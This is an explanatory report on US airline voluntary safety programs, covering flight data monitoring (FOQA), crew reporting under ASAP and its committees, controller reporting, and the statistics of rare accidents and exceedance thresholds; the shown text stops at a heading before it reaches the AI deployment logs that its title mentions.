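# Airline voluntary safety programs and flight data monitoring, and what AI deployment logs could borrow from them

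## Why airlines study flights that ended safely

Airlines use voluntary safety programs to gather evidence from ordinary flights, nearly all of which ended without harm, and to look for what could cause future accidents. Pilots and other staff file confidential reports. Computers scan the speed, height and control settings that airliners record in flight. This is called flight data monitoring or, in its voluntary US form, Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). Trained observers ride in the cockpit and take notes. US airlines also pool much of this material through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a partnership that began in 2007.

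The older way to improve safety is to investigate crashes. Together with better engines, airframes and radar, this served the industry well for decades. According to the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997), the US accident rate fell dramatically between 1950 and 1970, then leveled off. By the mid-1990s it was about 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures. Because traffic was still growing, a flat rate meant more crashes. The commission cited a Boeing projection that, at the existing worldwide rate, an airliner would crash somewhere almost every week by 2015.

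### What a year without an accident proves

At 0.3 per million, accidents are too rare for an airline to learn much from counting its own. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is still about 3/n. The statistician Hanley published this rule in 1983. Eypasch (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warning them against calling an operation safe just because nobody had yet died of it.

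Let p be the chance of a fatal accident on one flight. If flights are independent and equally risky, the chance of n flights in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Now take an airline with 300,000 flights a year and no accident this year. The bound is 3/300,000, or 10 fatal accidents per million flights, which is 33 times the national rate the commission reported. Here is how often such an airline would have a clean year at various true levels of risk:

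| True rate (fatal accidents per million flights) | Expected accidents in 300,000 flights | Chance of a clean year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06 | 0.018 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 64% |
| 10 | 3 | 5% |

An airline with five times the national average rate of fatal accidents would still have none in most years. The airline would need ten million flights without a fatal accident to bring the upper bound on its estimated rate down to the national rate. That would take 33 years, and by then it would have replaced most of its aircraft and crews.

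One could object that nobody seriously thinks an established US airline might have a rate of 10 per million. Winkler, Smith and Fryback make a general version of this objection in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. They recommend a Bayesian calculation that starts from everything already known about the risk, and they warn that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. That seems right, and their approach would greatly lower the estimate for this airline. But it wouldn't make the clean year stronger evidence. A clean year is only about 1.4 times as likely at an average airline as at one with five times the rate (91% against 64%), so the safety manager should believe almost the same in December as she did in January.

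A year with one accident is not much more informative. The airline's rate for the year jumps to 3.3 per million, but at the national rate about one in twelve airlines of this size would have at least one fatal accident in a year by chance. Real flights are also not independent. Hundreds of them share a runway, a procedure or a faulty part, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

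The rarity of accidents is a problem for regulators too. The commission noted that a safety improvement can be hard to justify under cost-benefit rules when the accidents it would prevent hardly ever happen.

### Precursors

Airlines can instead count precursors, which are events or conditions that often precede a kind of accident and are far more common than the accident itself. One example is an approach that is too fast close to the ground. Nearly all such approaches end in a normal landing, but a very few end past the far end of the runway.

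Suppose a precursor occurs once in a thousand flights. The same airline has about 300 cases a year, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about 17. If next year's count is 400, something has changed, and the airline can tell within months.

Real counts are similarly lopsided. For UK passenger flights in aircraft over 5.7 tonnes between 2000 and 2009, Walker's *Redefining the Incidents to Learn From* reports no deaths, 179 incidents, and 49,000 less serious events classed as "occurrences". Occurrences rose by 20% over the decade, which Walker took as a hint that the industry's good results might owe something to luck. The rise may also mean that people became more willing to report. A study of Australian airspace reports from 1994 to 2001, summarized alongside Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004), found a significant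 increase and concluded that a better reporting climate was probably the cause.

A deeper weakness is that precursors are useful only if they lead to accidents, and Walker concedes that this link is "far from formally tested in many cases". The ratio of precursors to accidents also isn't fixed. A famous triangle from 1930s industrial safety research had a ratio of 1 to 30 to 300 from the worst accidents down to the mildest. A 1969 revision, which drew on 1.75 million accidents at 297 companies, raised the last figure to 600. The ratios also differ between industries, so nobody can calculate an accident rate by dividing a count of precursors by a constant.

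Flight recordings reveal precursors as exceedances, which are recorded values, or combinations of values, that cross a threshold set in advance for a phase of flight. A descent rate that is normal at 10,000 feet may be an exceedance at 500 feet. Airliners also carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which produces two kinds of alert that matter for safety analysis. A traffic advisory warns the crew of nearby traffic, and a resolution advisory is a more urgent alert instructing them to climb or descend.

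Finding precursors improves safety only if someone acts on them. Organisations usually do this through a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards, judging risk, applying controls and checking that the controls work. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013) gives an example. An airline measures its normal rates of descent. After introducing a new procedure, it notices that descents have become steep enough to nearly set off the ground-proximity warning. It judges the risk unacceptable and rewrites the procedure. It then keeps measuring to see whether descents have become gentler and to make sure that nothing else at that airfield has got worse, since a fix can move the danger elsewhere.

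### Who is involved

The airline runs the programs and has to fix most of the problems they reveal. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the US safety rules, punishes breaches of them, and operates air traffic control. These roles make it awkward for pilots to report problems to the FAA. It may use a pilot's admission of a mistake as evidence for suspending their licence, and it may have designed the approach that a pilot wants to complain about.

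The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a separate federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. It defines an "accident" as an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft, and an "incident" as any other event that affects or could affect safety. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, holds and analyses the pooled data in ASIAS for the FAA and the industry.

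Pilot unions negotiate what an airline may do with information about their members. Much of the bargaining is about de-identification, which means removing details that would reveal the crew, the flight or the airline. In the early US programs, software processed each recording and moved the flight number and the day of the month into a separate, controlled file, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Aviation Safety* (1998), which reprints a 1997 report by the auditors of the US Congress.

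### What each kind of evidence shows

| Kind of evidence | What it shows | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crew report | What someone noticed, and often why it happened | Whatever nobody noticed or cared to report |
| Flight recording | What the aircraft did, flight after flight | The crew's reasons, and anything without a sensor |
| Cockpit observation | How crews handle threats and errors on a normal flight | The great majority of flights, which carry no observer |
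| Pooled data | Patterns too thin for one airline to notice | Much of the local detail |
| Accident investigation | The chain of events behind one accident, in depth | How often a similar chain begins and stops short |

Flight recordings are mostly objective about the aircraft's motion, but they have gaps. The Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* cautions that recorders do not capture everything the crew saw on their displays, and that they may sample a value too rarely or too coarsely to record it accurately.

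Pilots' reports and flight recordings work best together, as a case in the 1998 Flight Safety Foundation volume illustrates. Airline managers knew from pilots' reports that air traffic control at some airports brought aircraft in high and fast, then required a steep descent, but they didn't know how bad the problem was at each airport. One airline's recordings showed far more descent-rate exceedances on the approach to one US runway than elsewhere, and the airline traced them to the air traffic control procedure. It took the data to the FAA, and the approach changed. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilot union, cited this sort of corroboration as a main reason it supported FOQA. Its members had been raising safety problems for years, sometimes without evidence to support them.

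### From 1962 to the fivefold goal

In the best-documented early program, the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British government laboratory, worked with several airlines from October 1962 to record data continuously from a small number of aircraft in normal service. Staff searched the traces for unusual occurrences and tried to explain each one, according to the CAADRP Special Events Working Party's *Civil aircraft airworthiness data-recording programme* (1969). Walker dates the start of routine monitoring to 1964, but the program's own report deserves more weight. The 2004 Flight Safety Foundation article credits TAP Air Portugal and British Airways with "pioneering work" in the early 1960s, but British Airways did not exist until BOAC and BEA merged in the 1970s, so one of its predecessors must have done the work.

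Airlines first studied routine flights to learn how ordinary service affected the aircraft, and began examining flying technique later. In the talk *FOQA*, Holtom, a British Airways captain, said the airline had used recorders for 40 years and run its exceedance program for 30. Trans World Airlines (TWA) began monitoring a few measurements from approaches and landings in the late 1960s, and All Nippon Airways started a program in 1974. American airlines mostly held back because managers and pilots feared that the data would be used in enforcement cases and in court, or published in newspapers. At the end of 1997, about 33 airlines outside the United States and four US airlines had programs. Three of the four US airlines used equipment from a demonstration project that the FAA had launched in 1995.

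By then, two crashes had changed the politics of airline safety. In May 1996 ValuJet flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people, and in July TWA flight 800 crashed off Long Island, killing 230. *Aviation Safety and Security* (1997), testimony from GAO, the congressional auditors, reports 380 deaths that year in accidents involving large US airlines, the most in 11 years. President Clinton appointed the White House commission, chaired by Vice President Gore, and in February 1997 it called for a fivefold cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, which would lower the rate from 0.3 per million to 0.06.

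The commission thought it "neither realistic nor desirable" for the FAA to rely on its own inspections to reach that goal. Airlines would have to monitor themselves, and aviation workers would have to disclose what went wrong. The commission said bluntly that nobody would disclose information that could get them fired, penalized or sued. NASA had been collecting confidential reports for the FAA since the 1970s, and some airlines had begun Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAP), under which employees report problems with protection from most punishment. Rules to protect voluntarily submitted information began taking effect in 2001, and full FAA guidance on FOQA followed in 2004. In 2005 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, made flight data monitoring a standard for airliners over 27 tonnes, though the FAA still describes FOQA as voluntary.

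Whether the United States met the 1997 goal depends on which estimate is used. ASIAS's own history cites a fall of 83% by 2007, a figure from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) put the fall at about 65%. Neither figure isolates the effect of the voluntary programs, since airlines were also installing better ground-proximity warning systems in those years. Because there were so few accidents, small decisions about which ones count can change the percentage a lot. The newspaper found only one fatal US airliner accident in the first nine months of 2007, in which a mechanic fell to the pavement while trying to close the door of a parked charter jet.

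## Crew reports under the Aviation Safety Action Program

Often only the crew knows why it acted as it did, and pilots who fear for their licences have a reason to keep quiet. US airlines, unions and the FAA created the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to encourage crews to explain anyway. Employees report what went wrong, the three parties agree on a remedy, and the FAA gives up most of its power to punish. The FAA made ASAP a national program in 1997. By December 2018, it had more than 600 active agreements and received over 100,000 reports a year, according to the FAA (2018).

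### One report, from filing to closure

Suppose a controller clears an airliner to descend to 11,000 feet and then gives it a different runway. While the first officer reprograms the flight computer, the captain dials 10,000 into the autopilot by mistake. The pilots notice at 10,500 feet and climb back. No other aircraft is nearby. This is an altitude deviation, a departure from the altitude assigned by air traffic control. Altitude deviations were still the most common subject of reports from US charter companies in 2025, according to Lynch (2025), in *ACSF*.

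The airline, the pilots' union and the FAA sign a memorandum of understanding that sets out which reports the program will accept and who decides. Memoranda differ little between airlines because they must follow the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020). Any party can leave at any time, for any reason, but the terms in force when an employee filed a report still apply if that report is already under review.

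Both pilots send a report to the ASAP manager, whom the airline picks to run the program. The manager logs the reports and passes them to the event review committee before it meets, with the names blacked out if the members prefer. The manager also tells the members about any earlier violations involving the same pilot.

If only the captain files a report, the committee may invite the first officer to submit one too. If the first officer misses the deadline, his part in the event goes to the FAA for investigation. Both pilots therefore have a reason to report, and the committee often gets two accounts of the same event.

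The event review committee has one member from airline management, one from the union and one FAA inspector. They can interview the crew before deciding whether to accept the report and what to do about it. They must decide by consensus, which the FAA defines as "the voluntary agreement of all voting representatives". Each member must find the outcome acceptable, even if they don't think it is the best one. The members need the authority to settle the matter at the meeting, and the FAA expects a program to fail if their superiors keep overruling them.

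However, if the members can't agree on a report about an apparent violation, or about a pilot's medical fitness or qualifications, the FAA inspector alone decides whether to accept it. The airline and union representatives know this when they argue with the inspector, so the inspector probably has more influence over the "consensus" than they do.

The committee would almost certainly accept the report of the altitude deviation, because the captain misdialled a number and neither meant to break the rule nor showed contempt for it. Once the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against the crew.

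The committee may still ask the two pilots to take corrective action, such as a training session on late runway changes. This action is not recorded in their personnel files or official training records. But if a pilot doesn't complete it to the committee's satisfaction, the committee excludes the report, and the pilot loses the protection as a result.

The committee has much more leverage over the two pilots than over the airline that trained them, because it can only recommend changes to the airline's procedures. It might suggest, for example, that one pilot only watch the altitude while the other reprograms the computer. The airline may adopt, change or refuse the recommendation, and the manager records the reason for a refusal.

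Finally, the committee tells each pilot how it resolved the report and closes the case. The manager publishes summaries without names so that other crews can learn from them. Once a year, the committee reviews its database to see whether its remedies reduced repeat events and whether later changes to a manual or checklist undid them.

### What the committee turns away

The committee can exclude a report on the following grounds:

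| Ground | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Reckless conduct | Gross disregard for safety, or deliberate indifference to it |
| Intentional conduct | An act or omission that the person knows is against the rules. The committee may make an exception for a captain who broke a rule to deal with an emergency |
| The "Big Five" | Possible criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification |
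| Outside the job | Events in which the employee was not acting within the scope of employment |
| Repetition | The same or a similar violation by the same person, from a cause that the committee has already tried to correct. Exclusion is optional |
| Lateness | The committee decides whether accepting a late report would serve safety |
| Unfinished remedy | The employee does not complete the corrective action |

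The consequences of excluding a report depend on the reason for the exclusion. If the reason is one of the Big Five, the FAA may use the entire report as evidence, along with anything the pilot told the committee in interviews. The FAA may also involve the police, and the airline may use the report to discipline the pilot. If the investigation clears the pilot of all five, the report goes back to the committee.

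On any other ground, the inspector may tell his colleagues only the basic facts, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation. They have to build their case without the report, although they do learn where to look.

A report is "sole-source" when all the evidence of the event comes from the report itself. If nobody on the ground had noticed the descent to 10,500 feet, the pilots' reports would be sole-source, and the committee could not hold lateness against them.

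More likely, the controller saw the aircraft go low and filed his own report. The FAA then has independent evidence and investigates even if the committee excludes the crew's reports. If the committee accepts them, the investigation passes to the committee's own inspector and ends without action against the crew. Otherwise, the FAA can pursue the pilots on the controller's evidence. The airline may also discipline a pilot over facts it learned independently.

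### Section 320 and the empty chair

Since October 2018, a report has been presumed to meet the criteria for acceptance until the committee finds a reason to exclude it. Congress created this presumption in Section 320 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which the FAA reprints in *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*. If the airline circulates a report internally before the committee reviews it, the airline must attach a disclaimer saying that the committee has not reviewed the report and may reject it. The captain's colleagues in the training department could therefore learn about the runway change within days, without waiting for the committee's next meeting.

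The presumption doesn't make anyone immune. When the committee rejects a report, the report loses by law both the promise of no enforcement and its protection from public disclosure. Even then, except in Big Five cases, FAA policy is not to use the report's text as evidence against the person who wrote it.

Two months later the FAA let its inspectors skip some meetings, because the number of agreements was rising and the agency's resources were not. An inspector may miss a meeting if none of the reports on the agenda involves a breach of the rules, everyone on the committee has had training, the program is at least six months old, and the local FAA office judges that the company has a strong safety culture. An altitude deviation breaks a rule, so the inspector would have to attend a meeting about one. An inspector who misses a meeting still reads every report beforehand and every outcome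 afterwards.

The change saves time, but the reports that no longer require an inspector to be present include complaints about confusing charts, procedures and signs. The FAA is responsible for many of these, so its inspector could be absent from the discussions where the agency has most to learn. Without the inspector, the committee can also shrink to two people, because at some companies the ASAP manager is also management's voting member, an arrangement the FAA calls "not ideal".

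### The audit of 2009

On January 16, 2006, a contract mechanic died in El Paso, Texas, while looking for an oil leak on an engine that two pilots were running at high power. Within 24 hours the pilots asked for ASAP protection, and the committee accepted their report. An FAA inspector thought this was wrong and complained to the inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT), which includes the FAA.

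The complaint grew into a general audit, published as the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009). The auditors examined the programs at Continental, Comair and Delta between September 2006 and January 2009. They interviewed inspectors, committee members, airline safety staff and union representatives, and read the FAA's guidance and its inspectors' quarterly summaries. They did not obtain the crew reports, which the airlines kept strictly confidential. In January 2009 they counted 172 agreements at 73 airlines, including 66 for pilots, 44 for dispatchers, 43 for mechanics and 14 for flight attendants.

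The findings about the El Paso accident were embarrassing. The FAA's representative on the committee, who had once flown for the same airline, received the report a week after the accident, although the airline and union members had seen it immediately. He later gave those members a copy of the confidential statement by the inspector who had complained.

The auditors also argued that no accident belongs in ASAP. The point of the program is to learn about events that would otherwise stay hidden, and nobody hides a death. They pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes reports from crews and controllers, releases them to the public without names, and refuses accidents. (That system receives about 100,000 reports a year, according to Wiles, in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.)

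Some of their other criticisms had weaker support. They worried that employees saw ASAP as an amnesty, and some pilots did object to any follow-up, even extra training. Pilots at several airlines had left the program over such disputes. But the survey percentages in the audit come from tiny samples. In 2005, 5 of 10 pilot committees said outsiders saw the process as a "get out of jail free" card, compared with 2 of 12 in 2006 and 1 of 4 in 2007.

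The auditors also took the repetition of altitude deviations and checklist errors in the summaries, quarter after quarter, as a sign that a program was ineffective. But a large airline makes thousands of descents every week and will have some altitude deviations in any quarter, however good its remedies are. To tell whether the remedies worked, the auditors would have needed the error rates before and after, and they didn't have the reports. A better reason for concern, also in the audit, was that 4 of 10 committees in 2005 and 4 of 12 in 2006 said their company had not carried out some of their recommendations.

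Their strongest criticism was that hardly anyone outside the airlines could learn from the reports. One airline collected 310 reports in a single quarter, but the summary that reached FAA headquarters listed three improvements and did not describe the other reports. If a dozen airlines each had a few reports about the same badly designed arrival route, the FAA might never have connected them.

The FAA agreed with seven of the eight recommendations, including one for a national database, though it noted that NASA's system and ASIAS already did part of what the database would do. It refused to exclude accidents from ASAP. It argued that pilots trust the program and might be more candid in a report they write within a day than in a later interview with investigators. It added that a committee can fix a hazard long before an accident investigation ends. The auditors replied that NTSB teams usually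 arrive within hours and that professionals should be candid with them anyway.

The FAA seems to have held to its position. Its 2020 guidance defines reckless and intentional conduct, as the auditors wanted, but does not list accidents as grounds for exclusion. In 2009, the agency still closed an accepted report with a warning notice or a letter of correction if it knew of the event from another source, and with no action if the report was its only source. The El Paso pilots got letters of warning. The auditors wanted the FAA to tell employees clearly that they could still face such action. Instead, in October 2015 the FAA stopped taking such action on accepted reports, and it expected more people to report as a result.

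### How committees reach agreement

In May 2000, when ASAP was still a test with one airline's pilots, Sandia Laboratories studied how a committee makes decisions. Around the time of the audit, a second team spent 12 months interviewing experts and sitting in on meetings for the American Institutes for Research's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, and identified 36 practices.

To help committees handle internal arguments, the American Institutes for Research team advised the parties to settle divisive questions before the first report arrives, such as how the company will handle discipline when the committee has accepted a report. It also preferred a manager without a vote, since he can step in when members clash. The advice is sensible, but the FAA had picked the committees for the team because it considered them high performers. Without bad committees for comparison, nobody could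 tell whether these habits caused their success.

The controllers' version of ASAP has a different rule for deadlocks, which probably changes how committee members bargain. The FAA and the controllers' union launched the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP) in 2008 and finished extending it to all control facilities in October 2010. The FAA both employs and regulates the controllers. Each ATSAP committee has a manager from the air traffic organisation, a union representative and someone from the separate FAA office that oversees air traffic safety.

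Under the FAA's *Voluntary Safety Reporting Programs* (2021), a controller normally files a report within 24 hours of the end of the duty day. The facility manager treats the report as accepted unless the committee decides otherwise. The committee may exclude a report because it was late, for the same five reasons as in ASAP, or because the controller knowingly created a "substantial and unjustifiable risk".

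If the members can't agree, a second committee considers the report without consulting the first. If that committee can't agree either, the program normally deletes the report and takes no further action. The exceptions are reports that seem to involve the five forbidden categories, and events that at least two members rated as hazardous or catastrophic, which go to senior officials. So a member who wants to protect a controller may gain by refusing to agree, whereas in ASAP a refusal leaves the decision to the FAA inspector.

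### Matching the pilot's report with the controller's

The captain who dialled 10,000 feet knows what happened in the cockpit, but he may not know that the controller was handling a dozen other aircraft, or that three crews had already misheard the same instruction that morning. The Confidential Information Share Program (CISP) lets airlines and controllers exchange their accounts of such events.

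ATSAP analysts first remove personal details and link all controllers' reports about the same event. A joint team from FAA management and the union then picks out reports that an airline could use, and the airline's event review committee picks out pilot reports that concern air traffic control. Each side de-identifies its narratives and sends them to the other through a website. The FAA (2024) dates this practice to 2015, but the *ATSAP Briefing Sheet* (2012) lists nine participating airlines, so the practice must be older. According to the briefing sheet, many of the exchanged reports describe the same incident from both sides.

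Some problems are visible to only one of the parties involved. The 2012 sheet drew on 1,523 controllers' reports to warn pilots about leaving out their call sign when they reply on the radio. Pilots do this to keep the frequency clear, but it often backfires because the controller can't be sure which aircraft has answered, and the pilot has little reason to notice the confusion.

Taxiway signs at New York's LaGuardia airport were poor, so controllers were telling pilots to "hold short of the white concrete" or of the windsock. After an airline passed on a pilot's report about this, tower managers and the union inspected the site with the Port Authority, which then installed new guidance signs so that controllers could go back to standard phrases.

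Connell, an official of NASA's reporting system, said in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* that an analyst can start to ask why an event happened when both a pilot's and a controller's account of it are available.

### What reports reveal, and why their number is not a rate

The altitude deviation would hardly stand out in the flight data. The autopilot correctly descended toward the altitude the captain had dialled, and then the aircraft climbed a little. The controller gave the clearance to 11,000 feet by voice, so nothing in the data shows that 10,500 feet was wrong. The airline needs someone to describe the error in order to learn about it.

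Reports can also show what a crew was thinking. Flight Safety Foundation (2019) reproduced one submitted through CISP. The pilots expected one runway and had loaded another as a fallback. They received their approach clearance while changing radio frequency, and the pilot looked away briefly to set an altitude. The controller then asked which runway they were lining up for, gave them a new altitude and sent them straight to a waypoint, which the flight computer would not accept. A recorder could capture the aircraft's path and some of the settings, but not what the pilots expected or where one of them was looking. No sensor on an airliner measures fatigue, either.

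The weakness of reports is that someone has to notice the event, remember it until the end of the shift, and choose to write it up. The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report, and the airline knows neither. Suppose crews report 30% of 1,000 altitude deviations one year and 45% of 800 the next. Reports would rise from 300 to 360 even though deviations fell by a fifth.

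Something similar happened in air traffic control. Before ATSAP, each facility had a yearly limit on operational errors, and errors counted against its manager's evaluation and pay. The FAA removed the limits when it introduced the program. Reported errors then went up, according to *ATSAP*, an account by the controllers' union, NATCA. The union's explanation is that controllers no longer had a reason to keep quiet. This is much more plausible than flying having become more dangerous, though the count alone could not show which was true.

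The newest participation figures have the same problem. They come from charter companies, which are much smaller than airlines. In August 2025 Lynch wrote that the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs ASAP for such companies, had drawn reports from 292 members. The foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* lists 2,079 reports on 1,458 events in 2025, as several people often report the same event. The total was lower than the year before, which the foundation took as an encouraging sign that its members' remedies were working. It took the usual winter increase partly as a sign of good reporting culture. If the foundation treats increases as evidence of honesty and decreases as evidence of safety, it can't use the count to detect problems. To its credit, it also plans to watch for "reporting fatigue".

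The protection probably skews reports toward events that someone else had already detected, although ASAP exists largely to find events that nobody else noticed. A pilot gains most from filing when a controller has already noticed her mistake, since the FAA will hear of it anyway. If nobody noticed, she faces no penalty for staying silent. Under FAA rules, facility managers are even supposed to remind controllers that they may file after an official occurrence.

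Matching pilot and controller reports could, in principle, give a rough estimate of how many events go unreported. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by tagging some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. Suppose pilots report 200 altitude deviations at an airport, controllers report 150, and 60 appear in both sets. The controllers reported 30% of the events that pilots reported. If they also reported 30% of all events, there were 150/0.3, or 500, of which 210 reached neither program. But the method assumes pilots and controllers report independently. When a controller queries a pilot's altitude, both are more likely to file a report. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the true number would be more than 500.

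## How routine flight data becomes a safety event

Unlike a crew report, a flight recording doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, so it also covers flights that crews thought uneventful. But a recorder produces only numbers, and the airline has to decide which of them indicate a safety problem.

US airlines do this through FOQA. The FAA's 2026 paperwork filing, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, reports that 57 operators have a program and four are waiting for approval. The FAA expects 69 within three years. These counts don't show what share of flights the programs cover, because a few large airlines do most of the flying. *Perceptions and Efficacy of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Programs* (Lowe, Pfleiderer and Chidester, 2012) cites a 2010 finding by congressional auditors that airlines with FOQA operated most scheduled flights, although only 17%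 of smaller carriers had a program.

### From the aircraft to the analyst

Sensors measure airspeed, pitch, flap position, vertical acceleration and much else. The readings travel along the aircraft's data wiring to a unit that formats them for two recorders. The law requires the flight data recorder, which can survive a crash. Technicians can easily reach the quick access recorder, which can't survive a crash but may store more than 2,000 parameters (recorded variables). Recorders usually record each parameter once a second.

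The data then have to reach the airline's safety office. When the FAA issued its main guidance, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), technicians typically collected memory cards during scheduled maintenance, every 3 to 20 days, and someone mailed them in. Newer aircraft send the data over a wireless link at the gate.

Flight data arrives as raw binary. Software decodes it with a data map, which specifies where each parameter sits in the file and how to convert it into feet, knots or degrees. Each aircraft model and variant needs its own map. If engineers change the recording format and nobody updates the map, the software reads the wrong bits. The error is obvious if the decoded airspeed is 4,000 knots, but it may go unnoticed if the value is plausible, such as 160 knots.

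Analysts therefore check that the values are plausible and consistent, and compare them with the crash-protected recorder or with what people saw in flight. The software also calculates some values that no sensor measures. For example, it can find an aircraft's height above the runway during an approach by working backwards from the elevation at touchdown.

Next, the software searches each flight for exceedances, and an analyst decides which of them show a real problem. For example, if a crew lines up with one runway and then moves to a parallel one at the controller's request, the software flags a large deviation from the first runway's radio beam, even though nothing went wrong.

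In the FAA's model plan, the analyst has seven business days after the data arrives to do this. During that time the gatekeeper, usually a union pilot, may call the crew. The airline then permanently removes the identifying details, so nobody can ask the crew what happened. If the memory card spent 20 days on the aircraft, the pilots could get a call about an approach they flew nearly a month earlier.

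A monitoring team of airline staff and pilots meets about once a month to review the confirmed events as a group. The FAA considers combined data more useful than single flights for finding root causes. For example, the team would suspect the arrival procedure if every aircraft type descends steeply into one airport, but would look at how the airline trains its crews if only one type does. The airline then changes its training or procedures, or takes the problem to whoever can fix it. It also reviews the trends with FAA inspectors at least once a quarter.

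Finally, the team checks later flights to see whether the change worked. In *Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for air transport operations* (2025), the Australian regulator CASA also recommends checking for side effects. If the same events keep happening, the FAA expects the airline to look again for the cause.

### Defining an exceedance

A rule for detecting an exceedance has four parts: a parameter x, a condition C that picks out the phase of flight, a threshold θ and a minimum duration d. The flight has an exceedance if, for some time t,

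C(s) is true and x(s) > θ for every moment s from t to t + d.

For events such as flying too slowly, the inequality is reversed. Airlines can grade severity by setting several thresholds, θ₁ < θ₂ < θ₃, and giving each event the highest grade whose rule it satisfies. The FAA suggests, for example, that an airline might count every bank angle over 45 degrees when tracking trends but consider calling the crew when the angle reaches 60. Flight Safety Foundation's *2009 Annual C-FOQA Statistical Summary Report*, which covers business jets, uses two grades, "caution" and "warning".

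The FAA's guidance includes about 60 sample events. They use heights, speeds and a switch that registers whether the aircraft is on the ground, because some software can't identify the phase of flight. Some of the events have little to do with flying technique. A jolt of more than 1.3 g at under 100 knots on the ground, for instance, points to a rough runway or taxiway.

The sample event for a high descent rate uses vertical speed and height, and leaves the limits as "x" for each airline to fill in. Suppose an airline chooses a limit of 1,000 feet per minute, for at least three readings in a row, between 1,200 and 400 feet above the runway. It sets a second grade at 1,200 feet per minute. Here are some invented readings from one approach:

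| Second | Height above runway (feet) | Descent rate (feet per minute) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 900 | 940 |
| 1 | 884 | 1,020 |
| 2 | 867 | 1,110 |
| 3 | 849 | 1,230 |
| 4 | 828 | 1,260 |
| 5 | 807 | 1,180 |
| 6 | 788 | 1,060 |
| 7 | 770 | 970 |

Six readings in a row are above 1,000, so the flight has a first-grade exceedance. Only two are above 1,200, and the airline requires three for a second-grade event. If it required two, the same approach would have been a second-grade event. The minimum duration prevents a single bad reading from triggering an event, but it can also miss a real exceedance that is brief.

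### Turning events into a rate

Suppose the airline makes 24,000 flights in a quarter and gets usable recordings from 20,000 of them. The software flags 336 flights for high descent rates, and analysts reject 24 as false. That leaves 312 flights, and

312 / 20,000 × 10,000 = 156 per 10,000 flights.

Dividing by all 24,000 flights would give 130, which is too low because the airline couldn't have found an exceedance on a flight it had no data for. The business-jet summary avoids this mistake by counting only flights whose data include both the takeoff and the landing.

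The rate also depends heavily on the threshold. Take each flight's highest descent rate sustained for three readings, and suppose that these values follow a bell curve with a mean of 750 feet per minute and a standard deviation of 116. These invented figures reproduce the airline's rate of 156. With exactly the same flights, other thresholds would give:

| Threshold (feet per minute) | Exceedances per 10,000 flights |
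| --- | --- |
| 950 | about 420 |
| 1,000 | 156 |
| 1,050 | about 49 |
| 1,100 | about 13 |

If the airline raised its threshold by 5% in July, its chart would show exceedances falling by more than two thirds, although nobody was flying differently. Real flight data probably contain more extreme values than a bell curve, so the drop would be smaller, but still large enough to mislead a manager. The FAA warns that trends lose value when they mix old and new event definitions. The best remedy is to apply the new definition to the old recordings. But under the model plan, an airline periodically deletes its stored flight data, and it can't recalculate the trend from the old counts alone.

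A single threshold can also flag far more flights at airports with steeper approaches. On the usual three-degree approach path, an airliner with a groundspeed of 140 knots descends at about 740 feet per minute. On a 3.5-degree path, it descends at about 870. If descent rates varied as much around that higher mean as before, a limit of 1,000 feet per minute would flag about 1,300 flights per 10,000, more than eight times as many as on the three-degree path. Airlines can set different rules for different airports, and CASA gives the example of steeper approaches over populated areas.

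CASA recommends leaving a margin between normal flying and the threshold. The margin excludes trivial deviations and discourages pilots from flying to satisfy the monitoring software instead of following the airline's procedures. A pilot who knows that the software starts checking at 1,200 feet could descend too steeply until then and level out just in time. The software would record no exceedance, but the approach might be no safer.

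### Measuring every flight

Exceedance counts leave out most of the data. A flight whose vertical speed peaked at 990 feet per minute counts the same as one that peaked at 700. So airlines also take measurements, such as the highest airspeed on final approach, from every flight and study the whole distribution.

Tracking the monthly mean can reveal a change much sooner than counting exceedances, especially in a small fleet. Suppose a fleet makes 100 flights a month, and its mean peak descent rate drifts from 750 to 780 feet per minute while the standard deviation stays at 116. The expected number of exceedances nearly doubles, from 1.6 to 2.9 a month. But the fleet would have had three or more in about one month in five even before the drift, so a month with three would be weak evidence of a change. The monthly mean has a standard error of 116/√100, or about 12 feet per minute, so the drift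 of 30 is about 2.6 standard errors and would probably be noticeable within a month or two.

However, a mean can stay the same while a few flights become much more dangerous, particularly if most of the others become slightly gentler. Analysts also need to look at the extremes and separate the data by airport and aircraft type. They can only study measurements that someone decided to take.

### Searching for unusual flights

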